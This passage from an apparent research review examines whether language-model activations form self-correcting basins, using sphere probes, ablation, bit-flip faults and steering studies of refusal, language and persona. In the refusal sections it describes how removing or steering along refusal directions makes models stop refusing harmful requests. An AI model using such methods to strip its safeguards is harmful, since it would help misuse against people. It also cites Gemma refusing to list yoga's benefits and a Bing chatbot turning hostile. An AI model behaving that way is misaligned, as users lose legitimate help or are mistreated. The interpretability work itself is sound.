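The product Xᵀξ measures how similar the state is to each pattern. The softmax function turns these similarities into positive weights that add up to 1, and the new state is the weighted average of the patterns. A larger β gives more of the weight to the most similar pattern. *Attractor Memory for Long-Term Time Series Forecasting* (2024) treats the attention query as the state and the keys as the stored patterns, with β equal to 1/√d for keys with d entries.

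When the network stores two patterns of length 1 at right angles, its update depends only on u, the state's similarity to the first pattern minus its similarity to the second. One update takes u to tanh(βu/2). At β = 4, this is the same update as in the earlier two-basin example, x → tanh(2x). At β = 20, a state that starts at u = 0.3 reaches u = 0.995 in one update. *Sequence Learning Using Equilibrium Propagation* (2022) cites a general guarantee that one update brings the state extremely close to its end point. If β is 2 or less, the two basins merge, and every state drifts to the average of the patterns.

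If attention kept activations stable in this way, it should be the part of the network that flattens the output, and a disturbed activation should move towards one of the patterns in the context. But the patterns are the tokens of the current prompt, so they change with every prompt, and none is a permanent memory of a behaviour such as refusing. The forecasting model in *Attractor Memory* avoids this by using trainable vectors as keys, which stay the same for every input. A language model also applies each layer's update only once, multiplies the result by a further matrix, and adds it to the residual stream instead of replacing the state. So a disturbance can stay in the sum even if it doesn't affect attention's output.

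The measurements don't favour attention either. The freezing experiments in *Activation plateaus* (Shinkle and Heimersheim, 2025) traced the plateaus of GPT-2 Large to its MLPs. Finlayson and colleagues removed the context in many of their tests, so attention could retrieve information only from a start marker and the token itself, and they still found distinctive geometry around real activations. Hopfield's network illustrates complete correction well, but it probably doesn't describe how language models resist disturbances.

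### Measuring the layers along a circle

Finlayson and colleagues used a sphere probe to measure what layers do to activations. In its simplest form, the probe rotates an activation x from real text at constant length, as Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim did, but continues around a full circle, passing through −x when the angle θ is 180 degrees. It then runs all the points through a block of one or more layers and measures two properties of the output η(θ). Norm growth is the output's length divided by the input's length. Output speed, ‖dη/dθ‖, is how fast the output moves as θ changes.

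They first tried straight lines, but the activations at the far ends of a line are very long. Many models normalise a vector before computing what to add to it, so the addition stays limited in size however long the vector gets. At those ends, the block does little more than add a constant.

In Llama 3.1 8B, OLMo 3 7B and Qwen 3 8B, norm growth dipped around a real activation and was higher further round the circle. In several layers, the dip had a small bump at the activation itself. Finlayson and colleagues call the dip a norm-growth basin, but it doesn't establish a basin of attraction because it doesn't show where any point ends up.

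To see whether the pattern was specific to real text, they built three kinds of synthetic activation:

- Norm-matched activations point in random directions and have realistic lengths.
- Shuffled activations take each coordinate from a different real activation.
- Gaussian activations come from a bell-shaped distribution with the mean and covariance of real ones.

The norm-matched activations lay outside the dip. The other two kinds lay inside it but mostly missed the bump, and in many layers they got shorter. This shrinkage is informative. If a block adds c to an activation x, the new length satisfies

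‖x + c‖² = ‖x‖² + 2x·c + ‖c‖²

In thousands of dimensions, an addition c that was unrelated to the activation x would be almost at right angles to it, so the middle term would be close to zero and the activation would get longer. If the activation shrinks, c must point partly against x. The layers therefore cancel part of these synthetic activations, but that part may not be what makes them unnatural.

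A threshold on norm growth separates real from synthetic activations well in many layers. AUROC, the usual measure for such a test, is the probability that a random real activation scores higher than a random synthetic one, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The table gives the AUROC for real against Gaussian activations, which are the harder of the two synthetic kinds to tell from real ones inside the dip. The last column is for a second test, based on speed.

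| Model | Norm growth, layer 1 | Norm growth, best layer | Norm growth, last layer measured | Barrier between pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.851 | 0.983 (layer 18) | 0.555 (layer 31) | 0.963 |
| OLMo 3 7B | 0.618 | 0.997 (layer 21) | 0.742 (layer 31) | 0.984 |
| Qwen 3 8B | 0.765 | 0.965 (layer 26) | 0.478 (layer 36) | 0.938 |

The best layers separate real activations from Gaussian ones well, but the separation is uneven. In Qwen it drops to 0.690 at layer 16 and is no better than chance at the end. Since the Gaussian activations share the mean and covariance of the real ones, the layers must respond to structure that those statistics don't capture. This agrees with Giglemiani and colleagues, who found that their synthetic activations had no plateaus like those around real ones. Still, a network can treat unfamiliar inputs differently without correcting them, so these results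 don't show that later layers undo a disturbance.

### Low speed is not convergence

Output speed comes closer to measuring contraction. It also dips around real activations, with peaks at about 90 degrees on either side. But synthetic activations can sit in a similar dip, and the speed at a single activation doesn't distinguish them from real ones. When the circle passes through two activations and the block contains several layers, the speed rises to a barrier between two real activations, while two synthetic ones generally share a dip. Finlayson and colleagues used the height of this barrier to separate real from synthetic pairs, with AUROCs between 0.938 and 0.996 on 128 new pairs, depending on the model and the kind of synthetic activation.

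A barrier shows that the layers pull two texts apart. We have to compare the output with the input to find out whether they also pull nearby points together. The input moves along the circle at ‖x‖ per radian, so the layers shrink distances along the circle only where the output speed is below ‖x‖. Finlayson and colleagues mainly compare regions of the sphere with one another. If the output speed were 1.2‖x‖ near an activation and 5‖x‖ at the barrier, a map of relative speeds would show a deep basin, even though every small disturbance inside it would grow by 20 per cent.

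This possibility is realistic. Shinkle and Heimersheim connect plateau boundaries to earlier work in which classifiers learned to magnify the space near their decision boundaries. Stretching the space between two texts would help a network treat them differently.

The best evidence for correction in this study comes from following synthetic activations through many layers. Finlayson and colleagues inserted sets of 128 at various depths in Llama and tracked how their norms grew from layer to layer. On average, norm growth moved towards the values for real activations. For norm-matched activations, it started very high, became small and then approached the normal range. In one example, a norm-matched activation entered a dip in norm growth almost immediately, and a shuffled one eventually reached the bump. The researchers conclude that the model routes synthetic activations to more natural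 regions.

A more mundane possibility is that, after enough layers, the model's own additions to the residual stream can outweigh the inserted vector, so the sum may look natural even with the whole vector still in it. Norm growth can't distinguish this dilution from removal of the vector. Synthetic activations also have no undisturbed version to compare against. To tell dilution from removal, an experimenter has to disturb a real activation and track how far it differs from the undisturbed run, as *Detecting the Disturbance* did.

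It is also uncertain how far the results extend to reworded prompts. The missing context probably matters little for norm growth, since the profiles looked similar with the context restored. But the activations came from random tokens in random documents, and two such tokens differ far more than the same token in two paraphrases. Finlayson and colleagues expect a more complicated picture for the same token in slightly different contexts. Their experiments on refusal and output language measure behaviour more directly, but they rely on steering.

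### Neighbouring layers cancel part of each other's work

Something similar to the shrinking of synthetic activations happens in ordinary runs. Patrawala and colleagues found that neighbouring layers partly cancel each other in five of seven model families. The average cosine similarity between the two layers' contributions is −0.2, so if both write equally long vectors, the second layer removes a fifth of what the first one wrote. Contributions from layers further apart are mostly unrelated or point the same way.

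Models learn to cancel disturbances during pretraining, the first phase of training, in which they learn to predict text. OLMo 7B showed no consistent sign of this cancellation 5 per cent of the way through pretraining. By 21 per cent it had appeared in the middle layers, and it then strengthened and spread. Janiak and colleagues showed that plateaus also form during training, but they can form without this cancellation. GPT-2 has clear plateaus, yet it is one of the two families in which Patrawala and colleagues found no cancellation.

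The second layer responds to the first, and the two aren't merely responding to a common cause. Patrawala and colleagues added α times the first layer's contribution to the second layer's input, with α between −1 and 1. At α = 1, which doubles the contribution, the second layer opposed it more strongly. At α = −1, which removes it, the cosine turned positive, most strongly in early layers, as though the second layer were replacing some of what was missing. Between these values, the cosine changed almost linearly with α. When the team more than doubled the contribution, the second layer's ability to oppose it began to weaken.

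The cancellation is also selective. For a small disturbance v, a layer's response is approximately Jv, where J is the matrix of the layer's slopes, its Jacobian. Patrawala and colleagues averaged J with its transpose and computed the eigenvectors of the result. If v is one of these, with eigenvalue λ, the component along v after the layer is

(1 + λ)v

At λ = −1 the disturbance disappears from its own direction, at 0 it is unchanged, and at 0.5 it grows by half. The fifty strongest directions in the previous layer's contribution together made up at least 15 per cent of its variance, and their eigenvalues clustered around −1 and 0.5. Where neighbouring layers did not oppose each other, the eigenvalues clustered around 0. So a layer removes some of what the previous layer wrote and reinforces the rest. However, the averaging hides whether a disturbance that disappears from v reappears in other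 directions, because these eigenvalues describe only the part of the response along v.

Patrawala and colleagues suggest that one layer adds candidate features and the next removes those that don't fit the context. For the token "202" in "1,808,202", a layer might add "hundred", "thousand" and "million", and the next might remove the wrong ones. They did not test this directly, but some of their counts fit it, since tokens that depend heavily on context seem to involve more cancellations. In Llama 3.1 8B, a line break averaged 12.4 cancellations across the layers, while the word "sustainability" averaged 7.6. Each additional 1,000 tokens of context added about one more.

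A layer can reject a proposal without correcting an error. In the basin account, an error is a departure from what the model would have computed without the disturbance, and these runs had no disturbance. The proposal and its rejection were both part of the normal computation, and the layer may have been removing something that only the neighbouring layer used. If layers corrected errors in this sense, they should remove a foreign vector more thoroughly than a normal contribution of the same size. The scaling experiment doesn't test this, because the vector it added was a multiple of the normal contribution.

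The full set of eigenvalues supports the basin account somewhat better. About 3,000 of the 4,096 were negative, which suggests that a layer damps disturbances at least slightly in most directions. Disturbances would still grow in many of the other directions, and an attacker would look for those.

### Self-repair after ablation

In self-repair, later parts of a network compensate when an earlier part is disabled. Researchers test for it by ablating a component, often by replacing its output with the output it produces on unrelated text. In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) ablated attention layers in a 7-billion-parameter model from DeepMind's Chinchilla family as it completed factual sentences. In their examples, a later attention layer then contributed more to the correct prediction, and late MLPs, which normally lowered the score of the most likely token, lowered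 it less. These changes only partly made up for the ablated layer. The model was trained without dropout, a common technique that randomly disables parts of a network during training, so it had not learned to compensate by being trained with parts missing.

Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, ablated individual attention heads, the parallel units of an attention layer. They compared how much a head adds directly to the score of the correct token with how much the score falls when that head is ablated. If the head adds 0.5 and the score falls by only 0.2, the rest of the network has made up 0.3. They found this self-repair in models of several families and sizes, but the amount varied widely from token to token, and sometimes the prediction improved after the ablation.

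Some of the repair turned out to be arithmetic. Before a model computes its scores, it divides the final activation by a factor S that is proportional to the activation's length. Removing a useful head usually shortens the activation, so the factor falls to a smaller value S′ and all the remaining contributions count for more. The change in the score is

Δscore = (S/S′ − 1) · score + (S/S′) · Δdirect

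where Δdirect is the change in the head's direct contribution. With a score of 20, a head that contributes 0.5 and a ratio S/S′ of 1.02, the first term is +0.40 and the second −0.51. The score falls by just 0.11, although no later component has changed its output. Very roughly, Rushing and Nanda estimate that this effect makes up for 30 per cent of a head's direct contribution.

Another part of the self-repair comes from neurons that normally cancel some of the head's effect. Suppose a head adds x to a score and a later neuron that reads the head's output subtracts 0.7x. Removing the head also stops the subtraction, so the score falls by only 0.3x. Rushing and Nanda first assumed that self-repair was purposeful, but came to suspect that many cases are side effects of putting the model into states that never occur in normal use.

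*Every Ablation Is a Dose* (Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu, 2026) tested whether components start compensating after damage or oppose each other all the time. The team asked four models of 7 to 9 billion parameters whether statements were true or false. In each model, one or two neurons carried slightly more than half of the effect on the verdict. The team varied the signal of these core neurons by a dose λ instead of deleting them. At λ = 1 the signal was normal, at 0 it didn't distinguish true from false, and at −1 it was the signal from a matching statement with the opposite truth value. They measured how much each of 81 later components supported the correct verdict.

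A component that switched on only after damage would show a flat line followed by a rise. The team instead found straight lines,

E(λ) = a + γλ

where E is the component's contribution and a and γ are constants. Lines fitted at λ = 1, 0 and −1 predicted the contributions at the two halfway doses reasonably well, with R² (the share of the variation that the line predicts) between 0.65 and 0.91, depending on the model. Of the 81 components, 68 had a slope that was reliably different from zero. In 52 of these the slope was negative, so they opposed the core neurons in proportion to their signal. The other 16 reinforced it.

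This makes self-repair weaker evidence for basins. A component with a negative slope opposes the core neurons' signal whether that signal is right or wrong. If a disturbance turns the signal to "false" for a true statement, the component pushes towards "true", which looks like correction, but in an undisturbed run it pushes against the correct verdict. This makes the verdict less sensitive to the core neurons, but the component's response is a straight line with no threshold, so it doesn't create two basins.

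The study covers one task at one token position. The team also selected components that write words about truth or falsehood, so the proportion of opposing components may not be typical. But in a well-studied circuit in GPT-2 Small, seven of the ten attention heads that the test could reach followed the same rule, all with negative slopes. Rescaling explained at most 4.5 per cent of the compensation the team checked, far less than in Rushing and Nanda's experiments. One likely reason is that swapping a signal for its opposite shortens the activation less than removing the signal does.

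### Faults in the final layers

Hardware errors provide a test that doesn't depend on a researcher choosing a meaningful direction. In *Not All Errors Are Equal*, Huang, Di and Li (2026) flipped a single bit in a number while a model was running, to imitate the faults that radiation or ageing chips cause. They used three models with 4 to 9 billion parameters, including Microsoft's Phi-3.5-mini. The size of the disturbance depends heavily on which bit is flipped. In the common 16-bit format, flipping the lowest bit changes a typical number by at most a tenth of a per cent, while flipping the top bit of the exponent multiplies a number below 1 by 65,536. Flipping that exponent bit cut Phi's accuracy on a set of yes-or-no questions to 63 per cent, compared with at least 80 per cent when any other bit was flipped.

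If later layers remove disturbances, a fault should do more harm near the end of the network, where few layers remain to correct it. Huang and colleagues introduced the same type of fault at different layers while the model produced the first token of its answer. On science questions, Phi scored 85.2 per cent without faults. It scored between 81.3 and 82.2 per cent with a fault in any of the first 29 layers, and between 80.2 and 80.4 per cent with a fault in any of the last three. The other models also scored lower when the fault was in their last three or four layers. Huang and colleagues attribute this pattern to natural self-correction in the layers after a fault.

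The result goes in the direction the basin account predicts, but the drop in the last layers is only one or two percentage points, and Phi had already lost three or four from faults in early layers. This self-correction is far from complete. It also can't depend only on neighbouring layers cancelling each other, because Phi is the other family in which Patrawala and colleagues found no such cancellation.

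Accuracy also doesn't show whether a disturbance has disappeared. A multiple-choice answer stays the same as long as the correct option keeps the highest score, so a fault can persist to the end without changing the answer. An early fault may also lie in a direction that has little effect on later layers, whereas a fault in the last layer affects the scores almost directly. Within the last layer, faults did the most harm in the MLP's final step, whose output enters the residual stream directly. They did the least harm in the preceding step, which spreads the activation over several times as many numbers. The final step combines thousands of these numbers, so the effect of a single wrong one may be diluted without any mechanism that detects or corrects it.

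## Steering experiments on refusal and output language

The layer measurements mostly used arbitrary disturbances, such as random rotations, flipped bits and missing components. Steering instead pushes activations along a direction that changes a particular behaviour, so an experimenter can push until the behaviour flips and then examine the activations on both sides of the change. Researchers have steered refusal most thoroughly in this way. Output language is a useful second case because a single token often shows whether the model has switched languages.

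### The refusal direction

Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, worked with 13 open chat models of 1.8 to 72 billion parameters. They ran 128 harmful and 128 harmless instructions through each model and recorded the activations just after the instruction, where the model is about to start its answer. At any one layer, the refusal direction is the difference between the two averages:

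r = μ_harmful − μ_harmless

This gave them a vector for every layer at several token positions, and they kept the one that controlled refusal best on another 64 instructions.

The length of r is meaningful too, because adding r once turns the average harmless activation into the average harmful one. Adding r at one layer made the models refuse harmless requests. Gemma 7B, for example, would not list the benefits of yoga because yoga "can be dangerous and potentially harmful". When the component along r was removed, the models largely stopped refusing harmful requests.

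So the direction has a causal effect on refusal. But the removal experiment can't show whether later layers correct disturbances, because the team removed the component at every layer, which would delete it again if a later layer restored it. The addition experiment is more informative because later layers could cancel the change, and they didn't cancel enough of it to preserve the original answer.

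Wollschläger, Elstner and colleagues (2025), in *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models*, challenged the idea that there is only one such direction. Instead of averaging activations, they used gradient descent to search for vectors that cause refusal when added and prevent it when removed, with little effect on other answers. In models from the Gemma 2, Qwen2.5 and Llama 3 families, they found sets of up to five directions b₁, b₂, …, all at right angles, whose mixtures

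λ₁b₁ + λ₂b₂ + … (with no λ below zero)

also control refusal. Such a set of mixtures forms a cone. Larger Qwen models seemed to support cones with more dimensions.

A cone of this kind is a set of vectors that can be added to an activation, not a basin. Even the simplest threshold account predicts such a cone. Suppose a model refuses whenever a score w·x exceeds a threshold, where x is the activation and w is a fixed unit vector. Adding a vector raises the score if it points even slightly along w, as half of all directions do. If w is an equal mixture of five directions at right angles, adding a vector of length 1 along any one of them raises the score by 1/√5, or about 0.45. Each of the five will cause a refusal if the added vector is long enough.

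The removal results are harder to reconcile with a single score. If an activation points along that same w, removing one of the five directions lowers its score by only a fifth, which would stop a refusal only if the score was less than 25 per cent above the threshold. Wollschläger and colleagues also found directions that barely affect how strongly the others appear in later layers. In Gemma 2 2B, removing several of these together prevented refusal more often than removing one. They conclude that refusal depends on several independent mechanisms, but acknowledge that optimising every direction for the same target responses may have kept them from finding fully distinct ones.

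### Different vectors can have the same effect

Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026), in *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models*, computed separate directions for 11 kinds of refusal, including refusals of harmful requests, vague requests, requests that needed abilities the model lacks, and requests that treated it as a person. In Gemma 2 9B, the cosine similarity between pairs of these directions ranged from −0.06 to 0.92. Yet when added at high strength, nearly all of them made the model refuse almost every request. The refusals differed mainly in wording. Directions from requests that treated the model as a person led to refusals stressing that it isn't human, while directions from vague requests led to short expressions of confusion.

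Removing the directions gave less uniform results. Removing any single direction stopped at most 14 per cent of Gemma's refusals across a mixed set of harmful prompts, but removing a direction computed from all 11 kinds together stopped 81 per cent. In an older Qwen model, removing the best single direction stopped 74 per cent, and removing the combined one stopped 87 per cent. The Gemma result is roughly what we should expect if several signals add up to one decision. Strengthening any one signal enough would cause a refusal, but removing one would usually leave enough of the others to cause it anyway.

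A vector that induces refusal therefore doesn't reveal which direction the model itself uses. Venkatesh and Kurapath (2026), in *On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models*, give a mathematical version of this argument. For a small push of strength α along v, the model's output scores are approximately

o ≈ o₀ + αJv

where o₀ is the unsteered output and J contains the slopes of the output with respect to the activation. If Jn = 0 for some vector n, then v and v + n have the same effect, and so does v plus any multiple of n. Infinitely many steering vectors are then indistinguishable from their outputs. The proof covers only this linear approximation. J also changes from prompt to prompt, so a vector that has no effect on one prompt may have an effect on another.

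Venkatesh and Kurapath steered two models towards five traits, such as politeness and positive sentiment, but did not test refusal. They built one vector from the difference in means and another from the direction along which activations vary most. The cosine similarity between the two ranged from −0.54 to 0.32, but their effects on a trait never differed by more than about a quarter of a standard deviation. This agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, because their effects would also be similar if neither vector changed the trait much.

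Conversely, nearly identical steering vectors can produce noticeably different responses, because a small part of a vector can determine much of the shape of the response. In *The Sharp Directions Are Against You*, Azizi, Fayyazi and colleagues (2026) measured curvature, meaning how quickly the slope of the response changes as the steering vector changes. They then removed the part of each vector that lay along the most sharply curved directions. The remaining vector typically pointed within about 13 degrees of the original, but the curvature along it was lower by a median factor of four and by as much as twelve.

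Both findings limit what a steering curve can show about basins. A flat output may mean only that the layers don't use the steering direction, and an abrupt change may come from a minor component of the vector rather than from crossing the edge of the behaviour's basin.

### How refusal changes with steering strength

Joad and colleagues steered Gemma 2 9B at four strengths, which allows a rough check of whether the log-odds of refusal rise linearly with steering strength, as the threshold account predicts. The table shows the share of 100 harmless prompts the model refused for three of the eleven directions, with the log-odds in brackets.

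| Source of the direction | Strength 10 | Strength 30 | Strength 60 | Strength 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Indeterminate requests | 22% (−1.3) | 40% (−0.4) | 71% (0.9) | 90% (2.2) |
| Requests that treat the model as human | 24% (−1.2) | 38% (−0.5) | 66% (0.7) | 97% (3.5) |
| Harmful requests | 25% (−1.1) | 59% (0.4) | 99% (4.6) | 100% |

In the first row, the log-odds rise by about 0.04 per unit of strength between 10 and 60 and by about 0.03 after that, which is close to a straight line. In the last row, they rise almost twice as fast between 30 and 60 as between 10 and 30. But the 99 per cent figure depends on a single prompt that the model still answered, so that estimate is very uncertain.

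The results are least clear where the push is weak, which is the most important part of the curve. The team had chosen the prompts so that the unsteered model refused half of the harmless ones. At strength 10, it refused only 20 to 29 per cent of them, depending on the direction. A push towards refusal shouldn't reduce refusals, so something besides strength may have changed between the unsteered and steered runs. These figures therefore can't show whether there is a plateau at low strengths.

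Curves of this kind also combine many prompts, so they don't show how any one prompt behaves. If every prompt has a sharp boundary but at a different steering strength, the overall refusal rate rises smoothly as more prompts cross their boundaries. A smooth curve for 100 prompts is therefore compatible with an abrupt switch in each of them. To tell the accounts apart, an experimenter would need to plot the log-odds of refusal for individual prompts. Bigelow and colleagues found that their linear formula fit closely, but mostly for personality rather than refusal.

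Vu and Nguyen (2025), in *Angular Steering*, varied the direction of the push instead of its strength. They rotated activations through a full circle in ten-degree steps, within a plane that contains the refusal direction. Models of 3 to 14 billion parameters refused harmful requests along one arc of the circle and complied along the opposite arc, although the effect was weak in Gemma 2 9B. Rotating activations in a random plane had little or no effect on refusal in five of the six models tested.

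Two opposite arcs look like two basins, but a threshold produces them as well. As an activation rotates through an angle θ, its score along any fixed direction follows a cosine,

s(θ) = A cos(θ − θ₀) + B

where A, B and θ₀ are constants. The score is above a given threshold along one continuous arc and below it along the rest. Between the two arcs, the models often gave intermediate answers. When Vu and Nguyen asked Qwen2.5 7B to create a hoax website, it refused at 20 degrees and complied at 200. At 100 degrees it said that it wouldn't build a real site but described an example, and at 300 it called the idea unethical and offered a guide to spotting misinformation. Two basins with a single wall between them don't predict these mixed answers, though additional basins could account for them.

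The S-shaped curve does not hold at very high steering strengths. *Discovering Millions of Interpretable Features with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) reports that refusal of unsafe requests in Qwen3-1.7B and Qwen3-4B peaks at moderate strength and falls almost to zero at much higher strengths. On the basin account, steering this strong pushes the activation through the refusal region and out the other side.

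A model without basins can also produce a refusal rate that rises and then falls as steering gets stronger. Suppose the simplified model in *Towards Understanding Steering Strength* has three tokens with probabilities of 0.90, 0.09 and 0.01, and the second token begins a refusal. If steering weights them by exp(αM), with M equal to 0, 1 and 2 respectively, the second token's probability rises from 0.09 to 0.32 at α = 2 because the first token's probability falls. By α = 5 it has dropped to 0.06 because the third token has overtaken it.

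The same paper proves that a full transformer's next-token probabilities stop depending on the prompt when the steering is strong enough. This happens because the later layers normalise their input, so the steering eventually outweighs everything they add. When the team steered models towards joy at a strength of 200, the most likely tokens included "happiness", "ecstatic" and "laughter". A model in this state can't write a proper refusal, whatever the steering direction.

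### Maps of the refusal and compliance regions

Refusal rates show only the final behaviour. Finlayson and colleagues also used a two-dimensional version of their sphere probe to map how the layers of Llama 3 8B Instruct stretch or compress the space around each token of an answer. The vertical axis of each map is the refusal direction, and the horizontal axis is a random direction. Dark areas mark low expansion, where the layers spread nearby points apart less than elsewhere.

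The maps cover two questions. The model answers "Why is the sky blue?" normally, and each token of its answer lies in a low-expansion region. Many of these maps also contain a second, shallower region in the refusal direction. The model refuses to answer "How do I poison someone?", and the tokens of its refusal lie in a deep region on the refusal side. Many of the maps for this question also contain a shallower region on the compliance side.

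The team also used the question about the sky to test steering only the first token of the model's answer. They chose a strength that put this token in the refusal region, and the model refused. Most maps of the later tokens showed more than one region, and the activations tended to lie on the refusal side. Researchers usually steer every token more weakly, but here steering one token strongly was enough to produce a refusal.

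The maps cover only two questions and one model, so they don't show how often the pattern occurs. The deep region around each token isn't specific to refusal, since the same team found that activations from real text generally lie in such regions. The second, shallower region is more interesting because it appears where the activation would have to go for the behaviour to change. A stronger test would use many requests and compare pushes that land in that region with pushes that stop short of it or overshoot it. If the region matters, only the pushes that land in it should reliably cause a refusal.

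The maps show that the layers stretch the space unevenly. This is a problem for the simplest threshold account, in which the final conversion to probabilities is the only source of the nonlinearity. But, as with the plateaus, units inside the network that switch on between two interpretations could produce this pattern without drawing activations towards any particular point.

### Steering from English to Chinese

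Finlayson and colleagues tested the idea quantitatively by making Llama 3.1 8B switch from English to Chinese. They averaged the layer-16 activations of Wikipedia articles in each language and used the difference between the two averages as a steering vector. Maps of activations from English, Chinese and Greek articles contained three low-expansion regions, one per language, and the English region was the largest.

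When the team moved an activation along the English–Chinese direction, the activation typically passed through two low-speed regions. The model's most likely next token was English in the first region and Chinese in the second. They reasoned that steering often fails because a fixed push stops short of the second region or overshoots it. Their method therefore sets the strength of the push separately for each activation, up to a maximum, so that the activation lands at the deepest low-speed point in the direction of the push. If the only other low-speed point lies in the opposite direction, which often means that the output is already Chinese, the method applies no push.

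They compared this method with two fixed strengths. The untuned one was the difference between the two averages, and they tuned the other on 1,000 English Wikipedia activations. They also computed an upper limit, called the oracle, by finding the best strength for each test case. The table shows the percentage of next tokens in each script under greedy decoding, where the model always picks the most likely token. The remaining tokens, such as punctuation, belong to neither group. The team used 10,000 tokens each from English Wikipedia and other web text.

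| Steering strength | Non-Chinese, Wikipedia | Non-Chinese, other text | Chinese, Wikipedia | Chinese, other text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed, untuned | 17.16 | 18.74 | 59.23 | 58.61 |
| Fixed, tuned | 11.18 | 8.18 | 68.07 | 74.81 |
| Aimed at the basin | 10.55 | 6.61 | 69.10 | 77.94 |
| Oracle | 4.43 | 3.92 | 79.13 | 82.36 |

Aiming at the basin beat the tuned strength on both sets of text, by small but statistically significant margins. On Wikipedia, it prevented 63 more non-Chinese outputs out of 10,000 tokens, closing about 9 per cent of the gap between the tuned strength and the oracle. On other text, it prevented 157 more, closing about 37 per cent of the gap. Ordinary tuning had already prevented far more compared with the untuned vector: 598 on Wikipedia and 1,056 on other text.

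The larger gain on unfamiliar text is the better evidence for the method. A strength tuned on Wikipedia may work less well on other text, whereas the low-speed points come from each activation. The team also derived the method from their hypothesis instead of searching for whatever worked. So the low-speed points contain useful information about how far to push an activation.

Finlayson and colleagues go further and conclude that the basins play an active role in the model's computation. The experiment doesn't establish this, because the threshold account also predicts that strength should vary between activations. If the model switches to Chinese when w·x exceeds a threshold t, the smallest push that works is

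α = (t − w·x) / (w·v)

where v is the steering vector. An activation far below the threshold needs a stronger push than one close to it, and a push well beyond what is needed may damage the output. A method that adjusts the strength can therefore beat a fixed one without any basins. The team compared their method only with fixed strengths and the oracle. A useful control would be to push every activation to the same final position along the English–Chinese direction, without looking at speed.

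*Compositional Activation Steering Across Languages and Behaviors with Contextual Gates* (Gurgurov, Maurya and colleagues, 2026) improves steering by adjusting only its strength. At each layer, a small trained component called a gate sets the strength to a weighted sum of the activation's entries plus a constant, without using speed or regions. Averaged over nine languages and 14 behavioural directions, this method scored 1.3 to 21.9 points higher than a constant strength in each of the nine models tested. The gain in Llama 3.1 8B was 17 points.

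These gains are not directly comparable with those in the table. The gates are trained on example responses and act at every layer, and their scores measure whole answers, including relevance to the question. Finlayson and colleagues' method needs no training and changes one layer. But the gates improve greatly on fixed steering without aiming at basins, so a small improvement over fixed steering is weak evidence that basins exist.

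### A single forward pass has no memory

In a system with two basins, the current state depends on the past as well as on present conditions. The earlier example x → tanh(2x) shows this if we add a constant push h at every step:

x → tanh(2x + h)

With h = 0, a state that starts positive settles at 0.96. If we slowly make h negative, the state stays positive until h falls below about −0.53, then becomes negative. When we bring h back to zero, the state settles at −0.96. It becomes positive again only when h rises above about 0.53. Between these two values, h alone doesn't determine the state. Physicists call this hysteresis, and testing for it is a good way to distinguish two basins from a steep threshold.

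A single forward pass can't show hysteresis, because each run starts from the beginning and, for a given prompt, the steered output is a fixed function of the strength. If an experimenter raises the strength to 10 and then runs the model again at 5, the output is the same as if the strength had never been raised. This is true however strongly the layers pull activations together, so none of the strength curves, rotations or next-token language tests could have detected hysteresis. A model can depend on its history only across tokens, through the text it has written and the stored activations of earlier tokens.

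Jones (2026), in *Chaos and bifurcations in continuous language-model feedback*, found true basins of attraction in a loop that feeds a language model's output back in as input. At each step, Qwen2.5-0.5B received a fixed prompt followed by a single vector, the average of all token vectors weighted by the probabilities it had just predicted. Each new vector replaced the last, so the state was always 896 numbers. The loop would be the Hopfield update, which can't cycle, if the transformer were removed. Jones proved that with the transformer in place, a two-step cycle and a three-step cycle can both attract nearby states at the same temperature and steering strength, so which cycle the model enters depends on where it starts. Ordinary generation is a different process, because the model picks a definite token at each step and adds it to a growing text.

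*Beyond a Single Direction* (2026) tests steering on models that write out their reasoning before they answer. It compares steering with the written reasoning held fixed, with no reasoning, and with reasoning that the model rewrites under steering. On 100 harmful requests that the models normally refused, fixed reasoning partly reduced the effect of steering, which worked better when the model could rewrite the reasoning. The team also took compliant reasoning written under steering and gave it to the model with steering switched off. They conclude that the reasoning text and the residual stream both carry the refusal. A map of activation space at one token therefore can't show everything that keeps a refusal in place.

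## Steering and clustering studies of persona

Refusal is one part of the character a chat model presents. By default, that character is a helpful assistant, which developers create in post-training. If a basin keeps a model refusing, a larger basin might keep it in character.

### The Waluigi conjecture

Nardo (2023) gave an informal version of this idea in *The Waluigi Effect (mega-post)*, calling a model's intended character a "luigi" and its opposite a "waluigi", after a Nintendo hero and his villainous double. A reply, *thoughts on the waluigi effect*, separates two of the post's claims. The first, the Waluigi effect, is that training a model to have a desirable property makes the opposite property easier to elicit. Nardo argues that this is partly because specifying a character takes a lot of information, but specifying its opposite takes very little more. The further claim, the Waluigi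 collapse conjecture, is that the bad characters are attractor states.

According to the conjecture, a model continuing a dialogue assigns probabilities to several possible characters and updates them with each new line. Polite lines can't rule out a bad character, who may be pretending to be good, but a single openly hostile line rules out a good one. As evidence, Nardo pointed to conversations in which Microsoft's Bing chatbot turned rude and never became polite again.

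Commenters on the post found a gap in this argument. Suppose the good character always writes A, the bad one writes A or B with equal probability, and both start out equally likely. After n lines of A, the probability of the bad character is

P(bad) = 1/(1 + 2ⁿ)

P(bad), the probability that the character is bad, falls so fast that B has only a 50 per cent chance of ever appearing. Another commenter replied that a model's context is limited. If it holds only the last ten lines, P(bad) never drops below 1/1025, so B is bound to appear eventually. If the bad character then writes only B, the good one never returns.

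Nardo conceded in the comments that the collapse isn't inevitable and that "attractor" may be the wrong word. The argument describes something closer to an absorbing state, which a process can enter but not leave, and which need not draw in anything around it. It also concerns only what the text implies about the speaker, so it describes self-conditioning rather than the geometry of activations. But it leads to a testable prediction, that models leave their good character more easily than they return to it.

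### Finding the default character in activation space

In *The Assistant Axis*, Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026) looked for the default character in the activations of Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B.

1. They prompted each model to play 275 roles, from debugger to leviathan. Five system prompts (instructions placed before a conversation) and 240 questions gave 1,200 answers per role.
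2. A second model judged how fully each answer expressed the role, and the team discarded those that didn't express it enough.
3. They averaged the middle-layer activations over all the tokens of the remaining answers, which gave a vector for each role.
4. They did the same for answers in the default character, and subtracted the average vector of the fully played roles.

The result is the Assistant Axis:

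v = μ_assistant − μ_roles

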